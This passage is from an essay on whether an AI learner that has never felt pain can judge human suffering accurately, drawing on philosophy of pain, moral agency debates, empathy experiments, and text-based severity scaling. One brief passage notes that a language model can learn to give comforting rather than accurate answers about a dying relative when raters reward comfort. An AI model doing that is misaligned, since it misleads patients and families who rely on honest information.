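Maya's insight also applies only to people who have no reason to put up with the pain. People clean their own wounds even though it hurts, and some accept pain as a punishment they deserve. The cancer patient might accept chemotherapy for a chance of several more years. Maya did not learn how strong such reasons are by stepping on a nail. She would have to ask people or watch what they chose, as the learner does. So the learner lacks an explanation of why people avoid pain, but it could predict their choices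 accurately without one.

### Sensation, unpleasantness and desire

Pain asymbolia seems to be a problem for both arguments. If patients with asymbolia are in pain and do not mind it, somebody could feel pain for the first time without learning why it is bad or why people avoid it. Mitchell uses their case to test theories of what makes pain unpleasant. On one theory, an unpleasant pain is simply an experience that represents damage to the body. But patients with asymbolia appear to have such experiences, which are not in themselves bad for them. One might pity a patient whose cut became infected, but pitying him for how the cut felt would be out of place.

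Mørch answers that unpleasantness is itself a feeling, and one that people with asymbolia lack. Nikola Grahek also described reports of the opposite condition, in which patients felt something unpleasant but could say nothing else about it. Mørch therefore restricts the argument to pain that includes unpleasantness, and knows of no evidence that anyone feels this without trying to avoid it. Kahane (2009) defends a related point in *Pain, dislike and experience*. Even if people could have the sensation of pain without disliking it, and that pain would not then be bad in itself, it doesn't follow that pain is bad merely because people dislike it. When pain is bad, it may be bad because of how it feels.

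These answers seem good enough to save the arguments. But asymbolia is another case in which experience can lead people to project their own feelings onto others. Someone who imagines a deep pinprick from her own experience will feel sorry for the laughing patient.

Other philosophers think that pain is unpleasant because of what the person wants. Mitchell describes one version of this view in which the person wants the bodily sensation to stop, and another in which the person wants the experience itself to stop. Either would explain asymbolia, since the patients have no such desire. The view also seems to help the learner, because people can say what they want and how much, and their choices are further evidence.

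This helps only partly, because on both versions, as Mitchell presents them, the unpleasantness consists in the *felt* frustration of not getting what one wants, and a learner that has never felt frustrated still lacks something. But if frustration arises only where there is an unmet desire, the learner can tell which pains are bad by finding out what people want, and estimate how bad they are from the strength of the desire. The desire theory of welfare makes the task easier still, since on that theory an unmet desire is bad for the patient whether or not she feels frustrated.

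### Acquaintance with another person's pain

A different kind of argument starts from people who know that others are suffering but do not care. Atiq wants to show, without assuming any moral facts, that such people lack some knowledge. Suppose there are two people, Anna and Ben, and Ben is in pain.

1. Suffering consists of a pain and a felt aversion to that pain, and Ben is acquainted with both.
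2. Nothing in the way they feel marks them as belonging to Ben and nobody else.
3. So if Anna were acquainted with Ben's own pain and his own aversion to it, she would feel the aversion as hers, and would want his pain to stop.
4. In reality, nobody is acquainted with another person's pain.
5. So a lack of knowledge helps to explain why people can be indifferent to the suffering of others.

"Ben's own pain" here means the particular pain Ben has, not another just like it. Two people with sunburn have two pains, however similar, just as two people who read the same newspaper usually have two copies.

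To support the second premise, Atiq asks the reader to imagine two people who share part of a brain and have one headache between them. Neither could tell from the headache alone that someone else had it too. Krista and Tatiana, conjoined twins with a bridge of neural tissue between their brains, are a real case a little like this. After a fall on a sledge, Krista said that she felt her sister's pain but that it did not hurt her, although their mother said that both girls eventually cried. Taken literally, Krista's report is a counterexample to the third step. Atiq thinks it more likely that she felt a milder pain or that the bridge did not carry all of the unpleasantness, but he admits that he is not sure what to make of the case.

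Gerrans mentions patients with asymbolia who say that their pain feels as if it does not belong to them. If a sense of ownership is part of what makes people mind pain, then Anna might not mind a pain that felt like Ben's. Atiq could reply that these patients have no aversion to their pain, whereas Anna would share Ben's aversion.

Since nobody can have this knowledge, Atiq proposes empathic distress as an approximation. When Anna is distressed to learn that Ben is hurt, she is acquainted only with her own feeling. But her feeling is unpleasant, as his is, and it may seem to her that she is in contact with his. She could end her distress by looking away, or by taking an anti-empathy pill if there were one. Atiq compares this to refusing to believe an unwelcome truth. If she helps Ben instead, she shows intellectual courage, a willingness to hold on to knowledge that is hard to bear.

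Atiq and Duncan, in *I Feel Your Pain*, rely on fewer controversial assumptions. They say "I feel your pain" could mean that two people have the very same pain or the same kind of pain, and in either case wholly or in part. Ordinary people can manage only to share the same kind of pain in part, as when two friends get sunburned together at the beach, but Atiq and Duncan think even this is very valuable. People in pain know in detail what it is like, but much of that detail fades soon after the pain stops. Sharing pain therefore gives people fuller knowledge of what others are going through, though they have to keep sharing it to keep that knowledge. The paper also suggests that someone who helps without any such experience is not acting for all the right reasons, though the help is still commendable.

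On both versions, human advisers are closer to the learner's position than one might expect. Atiq, like Russell, holds that no one else can be acquainted with a patient's pain. On the account he shares with Duncan, an oncologist who feels well has lost much of what she knew during her last migraine. Atiq and Duncan accept that someone who has felt a similar pain before can understand why another person's pain is bad without feeling anything at the time, but this does not cover a learner that has never felt pain. They also discuss Richard Boyd's view that beings with no capacity for empathy could still find out, though less efficiently, how well or badly off others are, for example by reading books on human psychology. They object that Boyd makes the link between empathy and virtue too loose. They think there is something wrong with a person who knows that a friend is grieving, and even takes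 steps to help, but feels no sadness. This objection is to the person's character, and it applies even if she has judged her friend's grief correctly.

People may also want others to share their feelings. Atiq and Duncan find this plausible and credit the idea to Olivia Bailey, who calls this "humane understanding". A learner that feels nothing cannot give the cancer patient this understanding, but it can still work out that she would want it and advise her doctors to find someone who will sit with her.

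### What torturers know

Torturers look like an obvious counterexample. A man who has received electric shocks himself may choose them for his victims because he remembers how much they hurt. He knows what such pain is like and does not try to relieve it.

Atiq's account allows the answer that the torturer knows that *kind* of pain but has never felt his victim's own pain. If he felt it, he would also feel the victim's aversion to it and have some motivation to stop, though Atiq does not claim that this would be the torturer's strongest motivation. Atiq also suggests that when people's ultimate aim is to hurt others, their desires probably rest on ignorance of what the victims suffer, which may be a reason not to empathise with those desires.

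The answer is consistent, but it makes the argument much less useful for telling people and machines apart. Only acquaintance with another person's own pain guarantees concern, and nobody can have that. People can feel similar pains themselves, but the torturer shows that this does not guarantee concern. So the fact that a machine has never felt pain does not by itself settle how it will treat people. The torturer may also be an excellent judge of suffering, since he needs to know which threat will frighten a prisoner most and how much pain the prisoner can stand. His fault is a lack of concern rather than inaccuracy, and Atiq's argument does not show that an unfeeling learner would be inaccurate either.

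### Véliz's moral zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines zombies that donate to charity, protect the vulnerable, and sometimes insult and betray people, all without feeling guilt, empathy or pain. She argues that they would not be moral agents, and that algorithms are not moral agents for the same reason:

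1. A moral agent can act for moral reasons and is responsible for what it does.
2. Acting for moral reasons requires understanding what it means to hurt or benefit someone.
3. Nobody can understand this without having felt pain and pleasure.
4. Algorithms feel nothing, so they are not moral agents.

Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason, since it has no idea what hurting is. Likewise, a robot that offers to carry someone's shopping is following an instruction and has no wish to spare their aching arms. She thinks an unfeeling system's values are at most items on a list, perhaps each with a number for its weight.

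Véliz thinks a general sense of pleasure and pain is enough to empathise with someone whose particular pain one has never felt. People who have never given birth, for example, can empathise with a woman in labour. Almost any doctor would meet this standard. However, she does not think that feeling is sufficient for moral agency, since psychopaths can feel pain.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, rejects the requirement of felt experience and names Véliz among those who defend it. Semler argues that an entity that feels nothing could have the four capacities that moral agency requires: acting intentionally, possessing moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding morality. Intentional action is the simplest case. A woman who takes her passport to Zurich because she believes Switzerland is a country need not feel anything in believing it. A teacher can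 want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling that desire. If beliefs and desires can guide people's actions without being felt, they might do the same in a machine. Defenders of Véliz can object that these unfelt states belong to people who feel a great deal at other times, and that this may be why the actions matter to them.

Moral concepts are more difficult. For Semler, having a concept means roughly being able to use it accurately and appropriately, which for a moral concept includes applying it in the sophisticated ways that people do. Nobody seems to need any particular feeling to have the concepts of democracy or equality. The concept of pain, which Semler also lists among those that moral reasoning may involve, is more likely to require one. If a machine can tell that a joke has hurt a widow's feelings and that a patient who lies still may be in agony, then by a standard based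 on use there is good evidence that it has the concept of pain. Véliz would say that it does not understand pain at all. Behavioural tests could not settle this, because the two sides would still disagree about a machine that passed every test.

Corporations may be another counterexample to the claim that moral agency requires feeling. Some philosophers hold that a company can be a moral agent, and so can be to blame for an oil spill, although the company itself feels nothing. Semler does not rest the case on this example, noting that companies have conscious members, so defenders of the claim can say that consciousness still plays a part.

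The dispute has practical consequences, but they mostly concern blame. Véliz mainly worries that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, those who design and use them will escape responsibility for the harm the algorithms do. One of her examples is software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality colleges in the United States. It looks for people in the poorest postal areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans, or whose searches suggest post-traumatic stress. The software cannot consider whether preying on them is wrong. But it may be very good at finding people who are struggling, and the colleges could not exploit them so efficiently if it were not. A hospital could use equally accurate software to decide whom to help first.

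### Whether the judgements would be wrong

A moral zombie by definition behaves just as a person would, so it would give the cancer patient's doctors the same advice a person would. Its lack of moral agency would not make the advice worse. Véliz therefore needs, and provides, a separate argument to show that an unfeeling system's judgements will be wrong.

Véliz doubts that anyone will build a machine that fully replicates human moral judgement, and she predicts that nothing without feeling will be able to identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately. Algorithms follow instructions, which she thinks are at best proxies for moral reasons. For example, a programmer who wants a machine not to cause suffering might tell it never to make people frown or cry, but then it would not vaccinate children. With an exception for vaccines, the machine might be right most of the time, but it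 would go wrong again in the next situation nobody had foreseen.

This argument bears on accuracy, unlike the ones about missing knowledge and moral agency, but the vaccination example gives it little support. The rule fails because crying is a poor measure of how well a child's life will go, and a machine that had felt pain would also fail if it followed that rule. Feeling can even make the decision harder, since a father who vividly imagines his daughter's fear of the needle may keep putting off the appointment. He needs information about the disease, and a learner that estimated the effects on the girl's whole life would recommend the vaccine.

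A language model can learn a bad proxy even though it does not work through a programmer's list of exceptions. The people whose preferences shape its training may prefer a comforting answer about a dying relative over an accurate one. This problem is serious, but giving the model feelings would not solve it if developers kept rewarding comforting answers.

Human feeling is also a proxy. Véliz describes it as an internal moral laboratory in which people imagine the results of an action before taking it, and flinch at the thought of an injury or smile at the thought of making someone happy. But a doctor's flinch is her own reaction, and she risks projecting it onto her patient, as Marama did with Bill. To check it, she has to ask the patient or rely on what similar patients have said, and a learner can use the same evidence.

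The ability to feel is more likely to help when nobody has yet described the harm. A surgeon testing a new knee brace can try it on her own leg and find within an hour that it is unbearable. The learner has to extrapolate from older braces or wait for someone to complain. Once the first hundred patients have reported on the brace, the surgeon's advantage is much smaller.

A learner without bodily experience would still miss something if pain has features that people never manage to put into words, as Atiq and Duncan think it may. But the learner can take account of such a feature without knowing what it is if the feature makes a patient rate her pain higher or give up more to avoid it. The feature would mislead a learner with unlimited evidence only if it made the pain worse for the patient without affecting anything she said or did. Her doctors would then miss it too, unless they had felt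 the same pain and knew that she was feeling it.

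## How far people's judgements of others' pain depend on their own experience

A few researchers have asked people with congenital insensitivity to pain how much other people's injuries hurt. If nobody can judge pain without having felt it, these people should be bad at it. Other researchers have studied how people who have been through childbirth, bullying or unemployment judge somebody else in the same situation, which they should do well if experience is what makes a good judge.

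### Judging injuries without having felt pain

Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, compared a large group of people who feel pain normally with twelve patients who had a hereditary disease of the thin nerve fibres that usually carry pain signals. In the medical examination, quoted by Neurocritic (2006) in *Misery and Empathy*, doctors pricked, pinched and pressed the patients' limbs and faces, and applied temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius. No patient grimaced, pulled away or showed any discomfort.

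Both groups did three tasks. They read short descriptions of events, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller or getting a mosquito bite, and rated from 1 to 10 how much each would hurt. They judged whether people's faces showed pain. They also watched amateur videos of accidents, in which a gymnast fell from a bar, a boxer badly strained an ankle and a skateboarder landed on his back, and rated how much pain each person was in. The videos did not show the injured people's faces or include any visible or audible reaction to the injury.

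The patients' ratings of other people's pain in the described events did not differ from the comparison group's. They were also about as likely as the comparison group to see pain in a face. But their ratings of the videos were lower and varied more from one patient to the next, and the accidents upset them less.

The result on described events is the most relevant to a learner that has only text. Someone who has never had a toothache can only have learned from other people that drilling hurts far more than a mosquito bite. Hearing about familiar injuries therefore seems to be enough to rate their pain as others do. But twelve patients are too few to rule out a small difference, and people often talk about dental pain, so the result may not extend to injuries they rarely discuss.

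People rarely talk about how much it hurts to miss a jump from a diving board. A viewer who feels pain normally can remember hitting the water badly, whereas the patients had to infer the pain from the fall alone. The surgeon with the knee brace had a similar advantage.

The patients' lower ratings may still be accurate, since people who feel pain may overrate how much a stranger's accident hurts. Danziger and colleagues compared the patients' ratings with those of other viewers, not with the skateboarder's own report, so the study did not measure empathic accuracy, which is how closely a judgement matches the person's own report. The spread in the patients' ratings is clearer evidence of error, because if one patient rates a fall three and another rates the same fall eight, at least one of them must be wrong.

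The patients also filled in a questionnaire about how strongly they tend to feel what others feel, and on average they scored much like the comparison group. Patients with higher scores saw more pain in both the faces and the videos, but this link was absent among people who feel pain normally. Danziger and colleagues concluded that people do not need a normal experience of pain to perceive it in others or to empathise. But people without that experience may greatly underestimate pain when emotional cues are missing, unless they are empathic enough to make up for it.

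This raises a difficulty for a learner that feels nothing, because the patients whose ratings were closest to everyone else's may have been using one feeling in place of another. Another explanation is that people who care more about others probably spend more time watching them and asking how they are, and so know more about what hurts. A correlation among twelve people cannot distinguish between these explanations.

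The hospital patient who cannot speak or signal is like the people in the videos because nobody can see her react, so an adviser that relies on reactions would probably underrate her pain. But she has a well-known disease, and thousands of other people have described both it and its treatment, which makes her case more like the questionnaire.

### Re-creating another person's pain

Many psychologists and neuroscientists think that people understand others' pain by partly re-creating it in themselves. On this theory, seeing a hammer hit someone's thumb sets off some of the same brain processes as being hit oneself. The observer can tell what the other person is feeling from this faint version of their state. Researchers call this simulation, mirror matching or shared representation. If it is the only way to judge others' pain, a learner with no experience of pain can't judge it.

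Most of the early evidence came from brain scans. Two areas, the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, become active both when a volunteer is in pain and when the volunteer learns from a signal that a loved one in the same room is getting a painful stimulus. But this overlap does not show that the volunteer is re-creating pain, because the same areas might respond to anything alarming.

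Researchers can test whether judging others' pain depends on having felt it by studying people who never have. In a follow-up study published in 2009, Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron scanned thirteen such patients and thirteen other people as they looked at body parts being injured and at faces in pain. They expected the patients to show less activity in the insula and cingulate areas, and possibly more in areas along the midline of the brain that people use when they take someone else's point of view, according to a passage from their paper quoted in ShockMD's *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009).

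Contrary to the first prediction, the sight of pain activated the insula and the cingulate area in the patients as well as in the comparison group (Jarrett, 2009, *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*). The researchers concluded that this activity probably reflects how emotionally unpleasant the scene is, and is not an automatic rerun of the observer's own pain.

The second prediction was better supported. Among the patients alone, higher scores on the empathy questionnaire went with more activity in the midline areas. The researchers took this as a sign that the patients worked out what others felt by imagining their emotions. Stronger activity in the insula and cingulate area went with stronger bodily arousal in the comparison group but not in the patients. According to a Cell Press release from January 2009, the patients' visual areas also responded less, which suggests that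 the pictures moved them less.

Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016), in *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals*, applied a normally painful stimulus to the patients themselves. "Pain matrix" is a common name for the set of brain areas that respond when something hurts. The two patients had a mutation that disables a channel in the nerves that carry pain but leaves touch intact. The researchers pressed a point a fifth of a millimetre wide into the back of each patient's hand 24 times, and did the same to four people without the mutation. Both groups felt it about equally strongly, at 4.6 and 4.4 out of 10. The four comparison subjects also rated it as painful, at 3.2 on average, while the two patients felt no pain. Yet the whole set of areas responded normally in both patients. Comparing two people with four can't reveal modest differences between groups, but one clear case of the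 full response without pain is enough to show that the response is not pain.

Damage to these areas does not always abolish pain either. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a patient who had lost much of the insula, the anterior cingulate and the amygdala on both sides. The patient still felt pain, complained of it, pulled away from it and sometimes reacted excessively. So the overlap in brain scans is poor evidence that observers re-create pain. For the same reason, the normal-looking scans from 2009 are poor evidence that people who have never felt pain understand it normally. Their questionnaires and ratings are better evidence of how well they understand it.

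### Whether felt and seen pain look alike in the brain

A whole brain area is a coarse thing to measure, and two different processes can take place in one. Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, therefore looked for patterns spread across the brain that track how much something hurts. They scored each scan as

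$$s = \sum_i w_i a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the activity at one small location in the brain and $w_i$ is the weight that location has in the pattern. If a pattern tracks pain, its score should go up as the pain gets worse.

In the main experiment, 28 volunteers felt heat of 46, 47 or 48°C on a forearm or foot and rated how much it hurt. In another session they looked at pictures of injured hands and feet, imagined the injuries happening to their own bodies, and rated those. An existing brain pattern for felt pain scored higher for the hottest stimulus than for the mildest in every volunteer. It scored higher for the worst pictured injuries than for the mildest in only 32 per cent of volunteers, which is not reliably different from chance. The team then trained a new pattern on the pictures, always testing it on a volunteer whose data had been left out of the training. The new pattern ranked the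 pictured injuries correctly in everyone but did no better than chance with the heat. The weights in the two patterns were almost uncorrelated (−0.03 across about 104,000 brain locations).

The two patterns also involved different parts of the brain. The pattern for pictured injuries relied mostly on areas that people use to think about what others believe and want. A further analysis could tell from the scans whether a volunteer was looking at an injured hand or an injured foot, without using the areas that register touch on those body parts.

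Other researchers have found more in common between felt and seen pain. *Felt and seen pain evoke the same local patterns of cortical activity* (2011) reports that in 28 women, fine-grained patterns of activity within the insula and cingulate cortex were the same when they felt pain and when they saw others in pain. Krishnan and colleagues reply that the shared patterns in earlier work also appeared when people felt disgust or saw unfair treatment, so the patterns may have more to do with unpleasantness in general than with pain.

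The two sides also disagree about the instructions. Krishnan and colleagues asked volunteers to imagine the injuries on their own bodies, partly to make seen pain as similar as possible to felt pain. Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier (2017), in *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, object that deliberate imagining may have had the opposite effect by replacing an automatic reaction with a thoughtful one. In a smaller experiment by Krishnan's team, fifteen people simply looked at the pictures. The felt-pain pattern again distinguished shocks from pictures in every case, but the seen-pain pattern did so in only 73 per cent of cases, which was not statistically reliable. *Can the Neural Representation of Physical Pain Predict Empathy for Pain*, which applied both patterns to three more sets of scans, still calls the question unresolved.

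If Krishnan and colleagues are right, an adult can judge someone's injury without simulating the pain, but may still have needed past pain to learn how. All 28 volunteers had presumably felt pain many times, so only studies of people who never have, like Danziger's patients, can show whether that experience was necessary.

Knowledge can also change how observers respond. Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety (2009) describe an experiment in which doctors who practise acupuncture looked at needles going into people's bodies. Other viewers showed activity in the pain matrix, while the acupuncturists showed it in parts of the frontal lobes used for reasoning and self-control, presumably because they knew that the needles did no harm. If the patient was comfortable, the acupuncturists' response was more accurate.

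### Dulling the observer's own pain

Scans can show that two things happen together, but a better test of re-creation is to change the observer's own pain and see whether their response to other people's pain changes with it. There are already signs that seeing others' pain affects one's own. *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy* reports that people who watched an actor receive painful heat found the heat they received themselves more intense and unpleasant, especially if they liked the actor. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) describes an experiment in which some healthy people said they felt actual pain when they saw pictures or clips of injuries.

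Braboszcz and colleagues used hypnosis to numb the right hand of 20 volunteers, but had to discard the data of three. Under hypnosis, the heat had to be about 1.3 degrees higher before the volunteers called it painful. In the normal state, photographs of hands undergoing painful procedures produced more activity in pain-related areas of the brain than photographs of painless ones. This difference disappeared under hypnosis, although the volunteers responded just as strongly to other unusual pictures. The volunteers only had to press a button when they saw a left hand and were not asked how much the procedures hurt, so the experiment shows that their brain activity changed but not whether their judgement did.

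*Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* (Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021) reviews a series of experiments in which Markus Rütgen and others gave people an inactive pill and told them it was a painkiller. These people rated both their own pain and another person's pain lower than people who had taken nothing did. A drug that blocks the body's natural opioids removed both effects, and an independent group got similar ratings with real painkillers. So the observer's own pain system seems to affect how bad other people's pain looks. The effect may not be specific to pain, because in a later experiment a placebo also reduced people's response to someone else's unpleasant touch.

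Hartmann and colleagues then tested a more precise version of the theory, after publishing their predictions. If observers re-create the sensation itself, numbing their right hand should make injuries to other people's right hands seem less painful than injuries to their left hands. The researchers rubbed an inactive gel on each of the participants' hands and said the gel on the right hand was a powerful anaesthetic. To make this convincing, they secretly gave the right hand weaker electric shocks than the left. They recruited 78 people and kept the 45 who gave usable data and for whom the trick worked. These participants then looked at photographs of everyday accidents to left and right hands.

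Participants rated injured right hands no lower than injured left hands, and their brain activity was no lower for right hands either. If anything, the anterior insula responded more to injured right hands. Unplanned analyses suggested that the placebo had some general effect on empathy. Hartmann and colleagues think that observers may share the unpleasantness of another person's pain without sharing where it is or what it feels like. That explanation fits both the earlier placebo studies and the new result. With 45 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect specific to one hand.

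The placebo findings support re-creation as an account of how people judge others' pain, but they also give some reason to doubt its accuracy. The observer's pill doesn't change the other person's injury, so if the observer's ratings go down, they must be less accurate either before or after the pill. A nurse who has taken a strong painkiller for her back may unknowingly give her patients' pain lower scores that afternoon. A learner that doesn't feel pain would not have this particular source of error.

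### Whether having been there makes people more accurate

In 2010, Sara Hodges and colleagues filmed 20 women who had recently had their first baby and showed the recordings to 60 other women: 20 new mothers, 20 who were pregnant for the first time and 20 who had never had a child. The closer a viewer's experience was to the filmed woman's, the more concern she expressed, and the more understood the filmed women felt when they saw her response. But the new mothers were no more accurate than the other viewers about what the filmed women had felt, and they tended to project their own experience onto the women they watched.

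Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020), in *Different faces of empathy*, criticise this study for its small sample and for not fixing a standard of accuracy in advance. They expected a larger study to show an advantage for shared experience. Their participants watched young women talk for two or three minutes about a painful experience, such as a fight with a parent or signs that a partner was cheating. Each speaker had rated ten of her own emotions, including anger, fear and guilt, from 0 to 6. The participants guessed these ratings and said how familiar the experience was to them.

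In all four studies (two preregistered, 803 participants in total), people who had been through a similar experience were less accurate at judging the feelings of the person in the video. Accuracy fell further when viewers first had to say how they themselves would have felt. In the fourth study, viewers with similar experience became more distressed by the video, which partly explained their lower accuracy. Such viewers may spend much of the video thinking about their own past.

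This is evidence against the idea that the best judge is someone who has been through the same thing, but the researchers could not assign people a history of betrayal, so those with similar experiences may have differed in other ways. Every viewer had also surely felt anger, fear and guilt at some time, so even those without the matching experience had what Cath calls silver knowledge. We can therefore infer little from the result about a judge who has never felt such emotions.

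Knowing about another person's situation seems to help people judge that person's feelings more than imagining themselves in it. Israelashvili and colleagues cite two studies in which people judged emotions in faces more accurately when they knew more about what had caused them. They also cite work by Tal Eyal and colleagues, in which people told to put themselves in another person's place took longer to answer and were no more accurate. A learner that cannot put itself in anyone's place may therefore be at less of a disadvantage than one would expect, provided that somebody tells it what happened.

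Too much experience can also make these judgements less accurate. *More experiences make people less empathetic to the inexperienced, study finds* (Granados, 2014) describes research led by Troy Campbell at Duke University. People who had heard a joke so often that they no longer found it funny underestimated how funny it would be to someone hearing it for the first time. A nurse who has inserted several thousand catheters could similarly underestimate how painful a patient's first one will be.

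### Whether having been there makes people kinder

In *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015) asked 112 people about a teenager who, after months of bullying by classmates, loses control in the cafeteria and hurts several people, including bystanders. They asked which teacher would be more lenient with him, one who had overcome bullying at the same age or one who had never experienced it. Of the 112, 99 chose the teacher who had overcome bullying.

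Other studies by Ruttan and colleagues suggest that this is bad advice. In one, 323 people read about the teenager and rated their compassion for him on a seven-point scale. Those who had been bullied gave 4.9 on average, and those who had not gave 5.4. This difference depended on his failure to cope with the bullying. When he put up with it, people who had been bullied were slightly more sympathetic than the others, and when he lashed out from grief over a dead sibling, the two groups hardly differed. Earlier researchers had also found that people who had acne when young felt more sympathy for a teenager with acne. Ruttan and colleagues accept such findings, and argue that experience makes people less compassionate mainly towards someone who is failing to cope.

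People who have been through something may know that it is easier than it looks. To test this, the researchers asked students to rate the competence of an employee who had given up halfway through an exhausting test, which involved memorising nine-digit numbers for 20 minutes. Students who were still tired from taking the test themselves gave the employee 54 out of 100, those who had never taken it gave 47, and those who had taken it a week earlier gave 42. The tired students and those who had taken the test a week earlier had learned the same things about it, so a difference in information can't explain why their ratings differed.

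Ruttan and colleagues think that people who have endured a hardship judge others severely partly because they don't fully remember how it felt. People who have got over a divorce can remember that it was the worst year of their lives, but they cannot feel the misery again, and they tend to underestimate how strongly it affected them. Psychologists call this the hot-cold empathy gap. Loran Nordgren and colleagues have found it for hunger and fatigue and, in a 2011 study, for pain. People who are comfortable underestimate how pain affects people, including how it once affected them. People who have come through a hardship also have a second reason to be severe, which is that they managed it and so expect others to manage it too.

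One of the studies came closer to measuring accuracy, as distinct from compassion. It asked 227 people how hard unemployment is to overcome. Those looking for work rated the difficulty at 5.5 out of 7, people who had never been unemployed rated it at 5.0, and people who had been unemployed but now had jobs rated it at 4.6. Forgetting may partly explain the last group's lower rating, but everyone in that group had succeeded in finding work, and some may really have had an easier time.

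If feelings fade in this way, it matters when a person describes them. A diary entry written during a kidney stone preserves the author's description of the pain at the time, even after they recover. A learner trained on text has many such entries, but also a great many memoirs by people who had been well for years when they wrote them, and it would need to treat the two differently.

Being in pain while judging someone else's pain does not guarantee sympathy, despite what the students' test suggests. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues, 2025) compared fifteen people who had spinal injuries and chronic pain with fifteen healthy people. The injured group described themselves as less empathic, and those whose pain had been most unpleasant over the previous eight months reported the least concern for others. The injured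 group was also slower to classify pictures of a needle in a hand as painful, but no less accurate, since the pictures were very easy. An earlier study found that people with spinal injuries scored higher than others on taking another person's perspective. It is hard to say which result is more typical, because the groups were so small and paralysis, as well as pain, could have affected the responses.

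### What people who feel no pain still feel

People with congenital insensitivity to pain still have other unpleasant experiences, such as grief, fear, shame and boredom. Jarrett suggests that the patients in the 2009 study may have drawn on such experiences to empathise with physical pain. One patient's only experience of pain was a tension headache, which doctors connected with the loss of a loved one. If all suffering shares a single quality of unpleasantness, these patients already know the most important thing about pain and lack only the details of how it feels in the body.

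The nerve fault in the patients studied by Danziger and Salomons also lies mostly outside the brain. These patients may still have whatever inherited machinery makes people find injuries horrible, and it may respond to the sight of a wound without any training. Similarly, Gerrans describes how, when people born without a limb see an injury to that limb in someone else, brain areas that contribute to emotional empathy respond, including the anterior insula. A language model has no such inherited machinery and has to learn everything it knows about wounds from what people have written or recorded.

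People who cannot feel pain still experience other effects of injury. A girl who walks on a fractured ankle without noticing still has to wear a plaster cast, misses out on her summer and sees her parents' alarm. She learns that injuries are bad for people from their effects on her own life, as well as from what others tell her.

The patients are therefore a counterexample to a strict form of the argument's third premise, that judging a particular kind of suffering requires having felt that kind. They do not refute the looser form, that a judge must have felt something unpleasant at some time. No experiment on people is likely to settle whether the looser form is true, since nobody seems to have gone through life without a bad feeling. The link with emotional empathy in the 2006 study slightly supports it. A learner that feels nothing would need some other way to rate the skateboarder's fall,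 such as a few thousand reports from people who have landed on their backs.

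## What words alone can teach about experience

Written accounts of pain can help a learner that feels nothing only if the way people write about pain depends on how it feels, and to a large extent it does. People call some injuries excruciating and others annoying, say which of two operations was worse, and explain why one pain sent them to hospital while another didn't keep them off work. Because their feelings influence their choice of words, a learner can get information about those feelings from the words without having felt anything.

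### How a program learns from neighbouring words

The simplest programs of this kind produce word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of a few hundred numbers. The numbers start out random, and the program adjusts them slightly each time it tries to predict which words occur near each other in a large body of text. Words that occur in similar settings help to predict the same neighbours, so their lists become similar. People use "odd", "strange" and "weird" in much the same contexts, and van Paridon and Lupyan suggest in *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence* that this is one way to learn that the words are related. "Throbbing" and "pounding" can end up with similar lists even if they never occur together, because people use both to describe headaches.

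If each list gives the position of a point, the difference between two words gives a direction. Subtracting the numbers for "cold" from those for "hot" gives a direction from cold to hot, and the program can rank other words by how far they lie along it. A language model also computes new numbers for a word each time it appears, so "sharp" gets different numbers in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit".

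### Five pains

Suppose a learner has read about five pains: a paper cut, a stubbed toe, a toothache, a broken wrist and a kidney stone. One writer says stubbing a toe makes a paper cut seem like nothing. Another says a toothache is far worse than a stubbed toe, a third that a broken wrist hurt more than a bad tooth, and a fourth that a kidney stone hurt more than a broken wrist. Five pains can be ordered in 120 ways, and these four comparisons rule out all but one. The learner can therefore place the kidney stone above the paper cut, although no writer compared the two.

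The comparisons do not show how far apart the pains are. Scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fit them, and so do 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50. Disagreement between writers can supply the spacing, because people are more likely to disagree about two pains that are nearly equal. In a common statistical model, if $p$ is the share of people who say that pain A is worse than pain B, the gap between their scores is

$$s_A - s_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

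With invented percentages, and the paper cut set at zero, the scores come out like this:

| Pain | Writers who call it worse than the pain above | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper cut | – | – | 0 |
| Stubbed toe | 90% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Toothache | 95% | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| Broken wrist | 60% | 0.4 | 5.5 |
| Kidney stone | 80% | 1.4 | 6.9 |

The toothache and the broken wrist are almost equally bad, and both are much worse than the stubbed toe. The learner can test this spacing on a pair it has not used. The odds are 3 to 2 that a writer will call the wrist worse than the tooth, and 4 to 1 that they will call the kidney stone worse than the wrist. Multiplying these odds gives 6 to 1, so about 86 per cent of writers should call the kidney stone worse than the toothache. If only 65 per cent do, one of the model's assumptions is wrong. For instance, people may disagree about toothache because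 some toothaches are much worse than others.

The method works badly when nearly everyone agrees. In a few hundred accounts, 99 per cent and 99.9 per cent agreement look much the same, but the second implies a gap half as large again. Writers can help by comparing the gaps directly. If many of them said that the step from toothache to kidney stone was bigger than that from paper cut to stubbed toe, the scores in the table would need correcting. The table's zero is also arbitrary, so the scores do not show that a kidney stone is three times as bad as a stubbed toe. To make that comparison, the learner would need a fixed point, such as feeling no pain at all. Errors of scale matter a great deal when someone has to weigh one harm against another.

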